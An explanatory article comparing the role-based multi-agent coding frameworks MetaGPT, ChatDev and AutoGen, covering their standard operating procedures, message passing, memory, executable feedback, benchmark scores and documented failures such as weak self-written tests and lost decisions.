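# Role-Based Agent Teams for Software Development: MetaGPT, ChatDev and AutoGen Compared

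## What are role-based agent frameworks and standard operating procedures?

A role-based agent framework is a software library that gives each of several language-model agents a job within a shared task. In software development, typically one agent drafts the requirements, another designs the program, a third writes the code and a fourth tests it. Some frameworks also fix the order of the work and the format of what each agent passes to the next. Researchers call these rules a standard operating procedure (SOP), borrowing the business term for a written routine.

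Three well-known systems date from the summer of 2023. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), released in July by a team from Tsinghua University and several partners, presented a simulated software company in which pairs of agents design, code and test software through conversation. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) followed in August with a simulated company whose agents exchange formatted documents instead of chat. Its team included researchers from the company DeepWisdom and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), also released in August, presented a more general toolkit from Microsoft Research, Pennsylvania State University and others. It lets a developer define any set of agents and program how they converse, with or without a fixed procedure.

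### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and returns a likely continuation. On its own, it keeps nothing between calls and cannot run a program. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in ordinary code. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness and defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness assembles the prompt, sends it to the model, reads the reply, runs any tool the model calls (such as a web search or a Python interpreter) and adds the result to the next prompt. It repeats this loop until the task is complete.

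The textbook defines an agent fairly strictly, as something that acts, observes the effect and adapts to the feedback. A model that writes a function, receives the error message from running it and rewrites the function qualifies, but one that only comments on another model's text might not. The 2023 papers, like most writing on agent teams, use the word more loosely to mean a language model with instructions, a memory of the conversation and, often, tools. In AutoGen, Wu and colleagues define an agent more loosely still, as anything with a role that can exchange messages, including a human.

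A role is the job that the agent's prompt assigns to it. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, a fixed text that comes before the conversation. The same model behaves differently under different system prompts. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), this is because the training data contain a huge number of characters and story patterns, and the model continues a dialogue to fit whatever character the text so far has set up. The character can drift because every new message adds to the text that defines it, and a user can steer the agent into a quite different character from the one its designers intended.

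A MetaGPT role has a name, a profile, a goal, a list of constraints and particular skills. For example, the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code. Qian and colleagues define ChatDev's instructing agent as $\rho(\text{LLM}, P_I)$ and its assisting agent as $\rho(\text{LLM}, P_A)$, where $P_I$ and $P_A$ are system prompts and $\rho$ is the act of setting the system prompt. Both use the same LLM, so a team of five specialists can be five prompts on one model, with the same knowledge and blind spots. Tools change what an agent can do, but a job title only changes which words the model is likely to produce, which may or may not matter for the code.

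### Why errors compound

These systems were designed to limit the errors that carry forward when one model's output becomes the next model's input. If the requirements contain a mistake, the design builds on it and the code implements it. Suppose a chain has five steps, each step is right 90% of the time, and no later step repairs a mistake. The chain then produces a sound result only 59% of the time. If a reviewer caught half the errors at every step, the figure would rise to 77%. An extra agent therefore helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, and a reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer may well miss the same errors.

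Hong and colleagues attribute the logical inconsistencies of earlier agent teams to "cascading hallucinations" from naive chaining, where a hallucination is fluent output that is false or makes no sense. They compare free conversation between agents to the telephone game, in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes down a line of people. They also criticize idle chatter, such as a product manager and an architect greeting each other and asking about lunch. Their remedy is to make agents hand over structured outputs, which are messages in a fixed format.

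Qian and colleagues, who developed ChatDev, report that what they call coding hallucinations (unfinished code, code that will not run, or code that ignores the request) often appeared when an instruction was too vague for the receiving agent to follow precisely. ChatDev therefore has the receiving agent ask for missing details before it answers. Its main concern is details that nobody supplied, whereas MetaGPT mainly guards against losing information as it passes between agents.

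### What a procedure specifies

A standard operating procedure specifies which role acts when, what it must produce and who receives the result. For example, MetaGPT's first hand-over might start with a user asking for a game of Gomoku, or five-in-a-row.

- **Who writes:** the Product Manager agent turns the user's sentence into a product requirements document.
- **What the document must contain:** among other fields, user stories (a player wants to undo the last move, for instance) and a requirement pool, which lists the features to build.
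- **Who receives it:** the Architect agent, which must turn it into a list of files, data structures and definitions of how the parts connect.
- **When the next role may start:** once everything it depends on has arrived. Without a requirements document, the Architect does nothing.

The same half-page procedure could govern a team of people. Hong and colleagues borrowed the idea from human companies, arguing that agreed standards for intermediate documents keep work consistent. In an agent framework, however, ordinary code can enforce parts of the procedure. It can keep the Architect from starting until the document exists, and check that the document has a field for user stories. Checking whether the stories are any good is much harder, and following this kind of procedure does not establish that they are.

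The order of the jobs also comes from human practice. The waterfall model, an old scheme for software projects, divides the work into discrete phases and runs them in sequence. Bhati (2026), in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, lists the traditional phases as requirements, design, implementation, testing, deployment and maintenance. Analysts write a specification, an architect draws diagrams, engineers write the code file by file, and testers check it. ChatDev takes over design, coding and testing. Qian and colleagues wanted one system to cover all three because earlier research had applied deep learning to single phases, each with its own data and model design, and the resulting tools did not fit together. A language model handles both prose and code, so language could connect the phases.

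The waterfall model's main drawback is that a misunderstanding in the requirements may surface only in testing, when it is expensive to fix. Many human teams moved to short repeated cycles for that reason. An agent team that follows the waterfall sequence also runs this risk.

### CAMEL and the two-agent conversation

A procedure specifies which agents talk to each other, but not how two language models can hold a useful conversation without a human. For that, ChatDev builds on *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method from KAUST in which one agent plays the user and another the assistant. In the paper's main example, a human supplies only an idea, a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate agent first makes the idea concrete by specifying that the bot should monitor social media for comments about a stock and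 trade on their sentiment. The stock trader then gives one instruction at a time, starting with installing the necessary libraries, and the programmer answers each with a solution.

If $M_t$ is the record of all instructions and solutions up to step $t$, the user agent $U$ and the assistant agent $A$ produce the next pair as follows:

$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1})$$

The framework adds the pair to the record, and the loop continues until the user agent outputs an end-of-task marker. Humans write prompts only at the start, which Li and colleagues call inception prompting.

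The prompts instruct each agent never to forget its role or flip roles, and they require the assistant to end every solution by requesting the next instruction. These rules address four recurring failures: assistants began giving orders, assistants repeated the instruction back, assistants promised to act and then did not, and pairs of agents got stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye. Prompting alone did not prevent these failures, so the code also ends a conversation when the assistant starts instructing, when the user agent gives no instruction for three rounds, or after 40 messages. ChatDev reports much the same failures and uses the same style of prompt.

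In CAMEL's evaluation, judges usually preferred the two-agent solution to a single reply from GPT-3.5, the model behind both agents, but the comparison cannot show that the roles were responsible. Human judges cast 453 votes on 100 general tasks, choosing the two-agent solution 76.3% of the time and the single reply 10.4%. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the two-agent solution on 76% of 100 coding tasks. The team also had advantages besides its roles. The agents could exchange up to 40 messages, and GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed each conversation into a final solution before the judging.

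### Steps, roles and separate agents

The difficulty with CAMEL's comparison applies to agent teams in general, because a team combines three design choices that people often treat as one. The Gomoku game can illustrate the differences between them.

A developer could split a task such as "build me a game" into steps without using roles, by asking one model in one conversation to list the features, then plan the files, then write the code. The developer could also assign the steps to roles by opening the requests with "you are a product manager" or "you are an architect", still within one conversation and one shared memory. A framework can instead run the roles as separate agents, each with its own system prompt and memory, and each receiving only what the framework passes on. The Architect, for example, might see the finished requirements document but not the discussion that led to it. This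 keeps prompts short and focused, but information can be lost when one agent hands work to another. Whether the benefits of separate agents outweigh this drawback is disputed.

Researchers try to isolate the effect of each component with an ablation, which removes that component, keeps the rest and repeats the same tasks. Wu and colleagues ran a simple one on a question-answering system built with AutoGen. When the retrieved passages lacked the answer, the assistant agent normally replied with a set phrase that triggered another search. In the ablation, it was told to reply "I don't know" instead, so that any change in the score reflected the repeated searching. Ablations of agent teams are harder to interpret because removing the Architect, for example, also removes the design document the Engineer uses. A drop in the score may then come from the missing document more than from the missing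 role.

### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@1

Much of the early evidence for agent teams comes from two collections of small Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 hand-written problems. Each has a function's name and inputs, a short description and an average of 7.7 hidden tests. One problem is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced Google's MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 tasks suitable for entry-level programmers, with three tests each. The researchers checked and edited a subset of 426 tasks by hand. The MetaGPT paper gives MBPP's size as 427 tasks, so its experiments probably used that subset. Unlike HumanEval's tests, MBPP's appeared in the prompt in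 the original experiments.

The usual score on both is pass@1, the share of problems solved by the first program submitted. It is one case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate $n$ programs per problem, count the $c$ that pass, and average over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

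For $k = 1$ the expression in brackets reduces to $c/n$. OpenAI's Codex model scored 28.8% on HumanEval in 2021 with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed on 70.2% of the problems. That gap matters for agent teams because pass@1 counts the programs submitted, not the model calls used to write them, so a team can draft, discuss and rewrite at length and still submit only once.

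Current models have largely solved both tests. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models score at least 95% on each, although the latest points in their chart are consensus estimates. They attribute most of the remaining errors to noise in the datasets. Memorisation partly explains the high scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a model that answered one HumanEval problem and then reproduced the next one in the test set unasked, and reports leak rates of 73.8% and 96.3% for two recent base models. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) concludes that even HumanEval+, a version with more tests, now serves only to connect new results to earlier work.

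A model that scores 95% on HumanEval leaves only about eight of the 164 problems for a team of agents to solve. The 2023 scores still show what teams added to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only on small problems. The median reference solution in MBPP is five lines long, which leaves very little work for an agent in the product manager role. Both company simulations therefore came with their own collections of larger software tasks, 70 for MetaGPT and 1,200 for ChatDev.

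## How does MetaGPT build software?

MetaGPT passes a one-line request through five agents in a fixed order, and each agent writes a document for the next one to work from. On the project's package page, Hong and colleagues sum up the design in a formula:

$$\text{Code} = \text{SOP}(\text{Team})$$

MetaGPT's procedure works as a function that takes a team of agents as input and outputs code. The "meta" in the name refers to metaprogramming, in which programs treat other programs as data.

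| Role | Reads | Must produce | Next reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Manager | The user's request | Requirements document: product goals, user stories, competitive analysis, requirement analysis, requirement pool, interface draft | Architect |
| Architect | Requirements document | System design: technical approach, file list, data structures, interface definitions, diagram of the order of calls | Project Manager |
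| Project Manager | System design and the documents before it | Task document: outside packages, purpose of each file, ordered task list, shared knowledge, unclear points | Engineer |
| Engineer | Task document and design | Code files | QA Engineer |
| QA Engineer | Code files | Unit tests | None; the user receives the software |

### From one sentence to a game

An early version of the paper uses a request for 2048 as an example. In this puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a grid and merges equal ones. The Product Manager first expands the request into a requirements document. The one for this game, printed in the paper's appendix, has three goals, five user stories and notes on seven existing versions (one has intrusive ads, another has unresponsive controls). Its requirement pool ranks five features by priority, with the basic game and the score display at the top level, P0,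 and difficulty levels at P1. In the run that Hong and colleagues describe, this step cost seven cents of a three-dollar budget.

The Architect reads the document and chooses Pygame for the graphics, SQLite (a small database) for the high scores and Pytest for the tests. It splits the program into seven files, three of which hold tests. It also draws a diagram of the data structures and another of the order in which the parts call each other. Finally, it creates the empty files.

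The Project Manager then writes a task for each file and puts the files in order, starting with the game logic and the database, followed by the graphical interface, the main program and the tests. For example, one user story includes a high score. The Architect adds a database and a file called `database.py` for it, and the Project Manager schedules that file before the main program, which connects all the parts.

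The Engineer writes the files in that order and reviews its own code, and the QA Engineer tests the result. The QA Engineer is included less consistently than the other roles. The 2048 walk-through ends with the Engineer, the early benchmark runs used four agents without a QA Engineer, and the package page lists the same four roles.

Hong and colleagues report that the Engineer produced an error-free game on the first try, but in their early tests a web version of 2048 scored 1 out of 3, which means only that the code runs. The programs in seven early test projects were small, averaging 192 lines of code, and MetaGPT wrote an average of 240 lines of documents to go with them. A project took just under nine minutes and cost about a dollar on average.

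### Profiles and actions

Each role starts as a short profile with a job title, name, goal and constraints. MetaGPT inserts these into a template sentence that opens the agent's prompts. The Product Manager's goal, for example, is to create a successful product efficiently. The Engineer's constraints are to write modular, readable code that follows PEP 8, the usual style guide for Python. The profile makes such code more likely but cannot enforce it.

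Tools give agents abilities that a prompt alone cannot. The Product Manager, for example, can search the web and draw charts with Mermaid, which turns text into diagrams.

The roles' actions contain most of the procedure. The Product Manager's action, WritePRD (short for "write the product requirements document"), has a template listing the sections the document must contain. The framework picks out the relevant parts of earlier messages, sends them to the model with the template, and splits the reply into named fields. If an attempt fails, the action can retry a set number of times.

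*Breakpoint recovery*, a page in DeepWisdom's MetaGPT documentation, lists the events that end a run, including a reply that the code cannot parse. A formatting error in a document can therefore stop the whole process, but a badly reasoned document still goes through if it has all the right fields.

### The message pool

The finished document goes into the message pool, a shared store that every agent can access. An agent that lacks a detail can look it up there instead of asking another agent and waiting for a reply. Without the pool, five agents would need up to ten one-to-one channels. Reading everything in the pool would fill an agent's prompt with irrelevant text, so each agent subscribes only to the kinds of message its role needs.

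DeepWisdom's *Agent Communication* explains how subscription works in the code. Every message has a `cause_by` field that records the action that produced it. The Architect watches for messages produced by WritePRD, and the environment, the software object that holds the agents and carries their messages, delivers them. The Product Manager does not need to specify the recipients. For example, a developer could add a security reviewer without changing the Engineer, by having the reviewer watch for the Engineer's code.

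Each agent in MetaGPT's software company must wait for all its prerequisites, and the order of the work mostly ensures this. For example, the Project Manager uses both the requirements and the design, but only has to wait for the design, because the design cannot exist before the requirements do.

Other teams need more careful setup. DeepWisdom's example is a team in which agent A splits a job into ten subtasks, B does them, C compiles the results, and D reviews the compilation and sends feedback to B. B subscribes to messages from both A and D and starts work when it receives either. An agent that needed both before starting would presumably need extra code to make it wait. The developer also has to decide when the reviewing should stop, because the environment keeps running as long as any agent has a new message to process.

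### Why documents instead of dialogue?

Hong and colleagues' best-known argument against dialogue is that messages get garbled as agents pass them on, but they also give other reasons. A fixed format specifies what the model should produce, which makes its output more predictable and keeps it on task. A complete document also saves rounds of conversation, and each extra round is another chance for the agents to lose track of the discussion.

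The MetaGPT paper also argues that some information is hard to express clearly in prose. When MetaGPT was asked for a content recommendation engine, the Architect drew a diagram of the main modules, including a user, a filtering model and a recommender, with the fields and functions of each. The Engineer also needed to know how the modules worked together, so the Architect added a second diagram showing the sequence of calls.

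The argument is most convincing for technical interfaces. A program breaks if two files use different names for the same function, and a shared definition prevents that. The argument is weaker for product goals such as making a game "engaging", which stay just as vague inside a labeled field.

Documents also have the drawback that they cannot answer a reader's questions. In ChatDev, the receiving agent asks for missing details. MetaGPT's template instead has a field for unclear points, which works only if the agent notices that something is unclear. In the printed requirements for 2048 and for a snake game, the Product Manager wrote that there were no unclear points. Yet the snake request was just "create a snake game", which doesn't specify whether the game should run in a browser, how big the board is or whether hitting a wall ends the game. The agent either settled such questions itself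 or left them to a later role.

### Running the code and fixing it

In the first versions of MetaGPT, an agent reviewed code by reading it. Hong and colleagues found that these reviews missed errors, which they blame on hallucination, so they added executable feedback:

1. The Engineer writes code from the requirements and the design.
2. It writes unit tests, which are short programs that each check one part of the code, and runs them.
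3. If the tests pass, it moves on to the next development task.
4. If they fail, it looks back through the messages in its memory, compares the error with the requirements document, the design and the code files, and revises the code.
5. It runs the tests again, and stops when they pass or after three retries.

Running the code gives the Engineer information that rereading it cannot. If a file uses an undefined class, Python will raise an error when it reaches that line, however plausible the code looks. The limit of three retries keeps a hard-to-fix bug from using up the budget, but the bug may still be there after the third.

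The tests are a weak point, because the agent that writes the code also writes them. If the Engineer writes code for 2048 that wrongly merges three equal tiles into one, it may make the same mistake in the test, and the test will then pass. Comparing errors with the requirements would not catch this, because a passing test produces no error to compare.

### When the documents are well formed but wrong

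The loop also does not check the requirements themselves. In the worked example in Appendix B of the paper's current version, the request is for a drawing program, but the printed requirements describe a color meter, a tool for measuring colors. The diagrams are still captioned "Drawing App". This may be an editing slip that put material from two runs side by side, so it is not good evidence of how often MetaGPT misreads a request, but it is a useful test of what the procedure could catch.

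The example's unit test would not catch the mismatch. The line that should import the code under test is commented out, so if the test were in a separate file, it would stop with an error as soon as it tried to use that code. It could run only if someone restored the line or pasted the program into the same file.

Even a test that runs may check very little. A test that sets a color and reads it back confirms only that the program can store a value. It would pass even if a color meter could not measure anything or a drawing program had no canvas.

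Better tests would not catch the main mistake, which is in the requirements. If the requirements wrongly call for a color meter, the Architect designs one, the Engineer builds it, and the tests check that it measures colors. Every document has the right fields and matches the one before it. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the requirements or the finished program with the user's original request. The requirements template has a field for that request, but in the printed requirements document for the 2048 game, the Product Manager filled it with a paraphrase.

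The documents for the simpler games have smaller faults of the same kind. The requirements for 2048 include a chart comparing the planned game with its rivals. The chart is titled "Reach and engagement of campaigns" and places each game at exact coordinates without giving any data. The snake game's chart has the same title and axes. These labels would suit an advertising report and probably come from a sample chart in the prompt. Both charts are valid Mermaid code, so they would pass a format check.

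The Project Manager's task document for 2048 also seems to contradict itself. It puts the main game loop in `main.py`, but its list of unclear points includes whether the loop should go there or in another file. Hong and colleagues print this question to show how a review can improve a document, so it may come from an earlier draft. Either way, filling in every field doesn't guarantee that the fields are consistent.

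### Limits and attempts to fix them

Hong and colleagues admit that the agents sometimes refer to images or sound files that do not exist. On complex tasks, the agents also use classes or variables they have not defined or imported. Missing image files were among the faults in Flappy Bird and a tank battle game, the only two of seven early test projects that failed completely. The developers acknowledge that MetaGPT lacks specialized agents and visual tools for user interfaces, and that it struggles with the varied demands of real applications.

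A major difficulty for users is interrupting an agent during a run or choosing where it should restart. In a case like the color meter, a person who read the requirements would probably see the mistake at once, but would have to stop the run before the Architect started, correct the document and resume from there. If the run continues, the user pays for a design, code and tests for the wrong product.

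The developers have since dealt with part of this problem. Version 0.6.0, from January 2024, introduced serialization, which saves the program's state to disk. According to DeepWisdom, this happens when a run ends normally, when an error stops it or when the user presses Ctrl-C. MetaGPT at first spread the state over several files, but the next version of the documentation describes a single file that holds the team, its environment, the roles and their actions. Saving the state should make it easier to recover from a crash or a deliberate stop, but the user still has to watch the run and notice that something is wrong.

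Another limit is that MetaGPT normally carries no lessons from one project to the next. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues describe an early method for changing this. After a project, each agent summarizes the feedback it received and stores the summary in long-term memory. At the start of the next project, the agent uses the summary to revise the constraints in its own role prompt. For example, an Engineer whose programs kept failing because of missing imports might add a rule to check imports.

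The method can change only those constraints. The developers still set the document formats, the subscriptions and the order of the roles, although an overlapping group of researchers later built AFlow to generate whole workflows automatically. The model that made the mistakes also derives the lessons from them, so a wrong lesson could become a rule that affects every later project.

### MetaGPT today

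MetaGPT is still free and open source, but its development has slowed. The first code dates from April 2023, and the developers made it public that June. In February 2024, they let users assign different language models to different roles and introduced Data Interpreter, an agent for data analysis.

As of October 2026, MetaGPT's package page still listed 0.8.2 as the latest release, and its sample settings named GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now very old models. In June 2026, RepoPilot, a site that summarizes activity in software repositories, reported that the code had last changed about four months earlier. It counted 11 active contributors, one of whom had made 59% of the recent changes.

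In February 2025, DeepWisdom launched a commercial product based on MetaGPT called MGX (short for MetaGPT X), in which users build websites, games and other software by chatting with a team of agents. On Product Hunt, a site for new products, the makers list five agents: a team leader, a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a data analyst. They list no project manager or QA engineer. The makers say that MGX follows real software SOPs but also that the team leader coordinates the tasks, which suggests a more flexible order of work than MetaGPT's. Users on the site complained that MGX was unstable, had bugs that broke their projects and used up paid credits quickly.

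In January 2026 the company replaced MGX with Atoms. According to KrASIA's *From MetaGPT to Atoms*, DeepWisdom's founder, Chenglin Wu, wants AI coding tools to behave like companies that help customers sell their ideas rather than like individual engineers. Atoms' own history describes the product as "built on MetaGPT and refined by MGX". Atoms covers market research as well as programming, and can set up user accounts, databases and payments.

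Atoms also has a Race Mode, in which several teams of agents build the same project in parallel and the user picks the best result. For this feature, Atoms advertises up to 45% better performance than leading proprietary products and up to 80% lower cost, but it does not name the products or describe the tests. Even if the figures are right, they are little evidence of the value of roles, because a single agent would also benefit from having several attempts to choose from, just as pass@k rises with the number of programs submitted.

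## How does ChatDev build software?

ChatDev builds a program through a "chat chain", a series of short conversations, each between two agents. For example, a chief executive agent talks to a chief technology officer agent until they agree, and only what they agreed on goes to the next pair. In MetaGPT, by contrast, the Product Manager writes a requirements document for the Architect to read.

The chain has changed since its first release. Qian, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Agents for Software Development*, the first version of the ChatDev paper, divided the work into design, coding, testing and documentation. In the version that Qian and colleagues published in 2024, the chain has three phases and five subtasks:

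| Phase | Subtask | Instructor | Assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design | Chief executive (CEO) | Chief technology officer (CTO) | Type of program, programming language |
| Coding | Code writing | CTO | Programmer | First version of the code |
| Coding | Code completion | CTO | Programmer | Code with its gaps filled |
| Testing | Code review | Reviewer | Programmer | Code revised after reading it |
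| Testing | System testing | Tester | Programmer | Code revised after running it |

The 2023 version also has a chief product officer (CPO), who helps the CEO choose the type of program, and an art designer, who orders images from a separate image generator.

### The chain in symbols

The 2024 paper defines the chain as an ordered list of phases, and each phase as an ordered list of subtasks:

$$\text{Chain} = (\text{Phase}_1, \text{Phase}_2, \text{Phase}_3), \qquad \text{Phase}_i = (\text{Subtask}_{i,1}, \dots, \text{Subtask}_{i,n_i})$$

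Here $n_i$ is the number of subtasks in phase $i$, which is one for design and two each for coding and testing. A subtask is a dialogue $\mathsf{C}$ between an instructor $\mathcal{I}$ and an assistant $\mathcal{A}$, plus a step $\tau$ that extracts the result:

$$\text{Subtask}_{i,j} = \tau\big(\mathsf{C}(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{A})\big), \qquad \mathsf{C}(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{A}) = \langle \mathcal{I} \rightarrow \mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{A} \leadsto \mathcal{I} \rangle_{\circlearrowleft}$$

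The straight arrow represents an instruction, the wavy arrow represents a response, and the circular arrow means the two repeat until the agents agree. The result can be a decision, such as which programming language to use, or a set of code files.

The agents follow a sequence of steps that they cannot rearrange during a run. In Hugging Face's copy of *chat_chain.py*, part of the 2023 code, the program reads the chain, the prompts for each subtask and the roles from three configuration files, which a developer can edit beforehand. In *Think-on-Process*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) criticize this approach as too rigid. Their team includes ChatDev's lead author, Chen Qian.

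### Keeping two agents on task

ChatDev relies mainly on CAMEL's inception prompting to keep its agents from swapping roles, repeating instructions or sending empty replies. IBM's *What is ChatDev?* describes the two agents' prompts as nearly identical. Both cover the subtask's goal, the two roles, the available tools, the message format and the stopping conditions.

To keep the agents from swapping roles, ChatDev's prompts state that one agent gives instructions and the other must write a specific solution. A run log on the blog site CSDN contains similar wording. To prevent repetition, the prompts limit each conversation to one topic. For example, the prompt for choosing the type of program, which appears in a log posted by the GitHub user dnhkng, forbids the agents to discuss anything else. Once they agree, one of them must reply with a single line containing a marker word and the decision.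 ChatDev looks for the marker, ends the conversation and saves the decision.

Ordinary code can catch some empty replies that the prompts fail to prevent. For example, in the Hugging Face copy of ChatDev's 2023 code, the program stops with an error if it has no code files after the programmer agent's first reply.

The prompts do not always work. Qian and colleagues noticed agents repeatedly thanking each other after making a decision. Agents also sometimes agreed but left out the marker, so the program had no decision to save. In that case, the program starts a new single-turn conversation in which an agent reads the whole discussion and summarizes the conclusion. The 2023 paper calls this self-reflection, and it happened about 1.2 times per project on average.

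### Two kinds of memory

Within a phase, the agents see the full dialogue so far. The 2024 paper calls this short-term memory. After $t$ rounds of phase $i$, it contains every pair of instruction and response:

$$\mathcal{M}^i_t = \langle (\mathcal{I}^i_1, \mathcal{A}^i_1), (\mathcal{I}^i_2, \mathcal{A}^i_2), \dots, (\mathcal{I}^i_t, \mathcal{A}^i_t) \rangle$$

The agents write each new message from this record in the same way as CAMEL's.

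Between phases, ChatDev discards the dialogue and keeps only the solutions. This long-term memory $\tilde{\mathcal{M}}^i$ collects what $\tau$ extracted from the finished dialogue of each phase up to $i$. The program adds it to the instructor's prompt for the next phase, $P^{i+1}_{\mathcal{I}}$, to form the first instruction:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{M}}^i = \bigcup_{j=1}^{i} \tau\big(\mathcal{M}^j_{|\mathcal{M}^j|}\big), \qquad \mathcal{I}^{i+1}_1 = \tilde{\mathcal{M}}^i \cup P^{i+1}_{\mathcal{I}}$$

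In ChatDev's 2023 code, for example, the reviewer receives the user's request, the type of program, any extra ideas, the programming language and the program's current code. It does not see the conversation in which the CTO and the programmer produced that code. Older versions of the program's code are also removed from the agents' memory, so the agents cannot mistake an old file for the current one.

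This keeps the prompts short, which mattered for GPT-3.5. However, a reviewer that cannot see earlier agents' reasons might mistake a deliberate choice for an error and change it.

### Asking before answering

In an ordinary exchange, the assistant responds to an instruction at once, even if it lacks a detail and has to guess. In communicative dehallucination, the two agents briefly reverse roles so that the assistant can ask the instructor for the missing detail before responding.

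| | Ordinary exchange | Communicative dehallucination |
|---|---|---|
| In symbols | $(\text{instruct},\ \text{respond})_{\circlearrowleft}$ | $(\text{instruct},\ (\text{ask},\ \text{supply})_{\circlearrowleft},\ \text{respond})_{\circlearrowleft}$ |
| First message | The instructor gives an instruction | The instructor gives an instruction |
| Next | The assistant responds with a solution | The assistant asks for a missing detail |
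| Then | | The instructor supplies it, and the assistant can ask again |
| Last | | The assistant responds with a solution |

In an invented example, the tester tells the programmer that the Gomoku game crashes because `main.py` uses a class called `GomokuGame` that Python cannot find. Before changing any code, the programmer asks, "Which file defines GomokuGame, and does main.py import it?" The tester replies that `game.py` defines the class but `main.py` does not import it. The programmer then adds one line, `from game import GomokuGame`, and returns the corrected file. If it had not asked, it could have written a second `GomokuGame` class.

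The tester may have no information that the programmer lacks. In the 2023 code, both receive the error report and all the current files, and both run on the same model. The question probably helps mainly by making the model write down the relevant details before it changes the code. If the tester named the wrong file, the programmer might well accept the answer.

The 2023 version used an earlier form of this method, called thought instruction. When the instructor told the programmer to finish all the unfinished functions, the programmer sometimes filled in functions that were meant to stay empty. So the agents swapped roles to identify which functions were unfinished, then swapped back, and the instructor asked for those functions specifically.

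ChatDev uses communicative dehallucination only for code completion, code review and system testing, not for design. Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong (2026) kept this arrangement in *UA-ChatDev*, which builds on the chain. The assistant's questions go to another agent instead of the user. If the user asks for a snake game and doesn't specify the size of the board, ChatDev's agents have to decide for themselves, as MetaGPT's do. Since September 2023, users have been able to take the reviewer's place and comment on the code, but only after the agents have written a version of the game.

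### Reading the code and running it

Before the testing phase, the code-completion step looks for unfinished functions. In the 2023 code, it does this with a text search for lines that contain only `pass`, a common placeholder in Python. The programmer agent gets up to five attempts per file. The search would miss a function that always returns the same made-up number, because it has no such line.

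In code review, the reviewer reads the files without running them. Under the 2023 prompt, the reviewer is supposed to give one comment at a time, starting with the most important, and explain how to fix the problem. The programmer then edits the code. The reviewer can notice that a requested feature is missing, which running the program may not reveal, but it can also miss errors, as happened in MetaGPT's early reviews.

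System testing runs the program. In the 2023 code on Hugging Face, the test starts `main.py` and waits three seconds. If Python reports an error, the tester agent summarizes the cause and the programmer agent fixes it. The test covers only those three seconds and doesn't click anything, so a game that crashes on the first click can still pass. MetaGPT's unit tests can cover more.

The 2023 program handles one kind of error without consulting the agents. If Python reports a missing module, the program tries to install it with pip, Python's package installer. This makes sense for a common library such as NumPy, but if the missing module were one of the game's own files, pip would look for an unrelated public package with the same name.

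### When a subtask ends

A subtask ends when two attempts in a row to modify the code leave it unchanged, or after ten rounds of conversation. Both rules save money, but the program may still not work when either one ends the subtask.

Code may stop changing because the program is finished or because the programmer cannot produce a fix. If the reviewer reports a fault and the programmer returns the same file twice, the subtask ends with the fault still in the code. The ten-round limit can also end a conversation halfway through a repair. The next pair of agents then receives the latest version, even if an earlier one was better.

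The 2023 version had looser rules, with up to five rounds each of review and testing. In the code on Hugging Face, review ends early if the programmer's reply contains the word "Finished", so the agent that wrote the code can end the review. Testing ends early when the program finds no error.

To limit the mistakes that carry forward from one agent to the next, Ogunsusi and colleagues added an uncertainty score for each response. Their version of ChatDev searches the web for more information if the score is too high. For a response of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words), they first rescale the tokens' log-probabilities $p_k$ so that they add up to 1, and then average the results:

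$$z_k = \frac{\exp(p_k/t)}{\sum_j \exp(p_j/t)}, \qquad u = -\log \text{Avg}(z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

As printed, this formula cannot measure uncertainty. Any $n$ numbers that add up to 1 have an average of $1/n$, so $u$ is always $\log n$ and depends only on the length of the response. Long answers would trigger a search and short ones would not, regardless of the model's confidence. The code used in the experiments may differ from the printed formula.

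### A game of Gomoku

The 2023 paper includes excerpts from ChatDev's work on the request "design a basic Gomoku game". The CEO first asks the CPO what kind of product to build, and they agree on a desktop application. When asked for a programming language, the CTO suggests Python with Pygame, a library for making games. The last line of that conversation is just "Python", which the program saves as the decision.

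The agents also brainstorm board themes, player avatars and special moves as extra features. A self-reflection step then summarizes these ideas for the later phases, but it changes the last one to "power-ups and special moves", although no agent mentions power-ups in the printed conversation. Special moves are also an odd addition to a request for a basic game, since Gomoku players just take turns placing stones.

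In the coding phase, the CTO asks the programmer for a complete program with a graphical interface. The programmer plans separate classes for the board, the game flow and the graphics, and writes the graphics with tkinter rather than Pygame. The choice of Pygame probably got lost because only the word "Python" reached the programmer. This does no harm here because tkinter works well for a board game, but a more important decision could get lost in the same way.

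The reviewer finds that the functions for detecting a winner and a full board are unfinished. It tells the programmer to look for five stones in a row, column or diagonal. The programmer's printed answer checks rows and columns but not diagonals, so a player with five stones on a diagonal would not win. System testing would not reveal this, because nobody places a stone during the test.

The system test finds the undefined `GomokuGame` class from the earlier illustration. In the printed dialogue, the tester explains that the class must be imported or defined. The programmer returns a file that imports a class called `GameBoard`, and the program passes the test.

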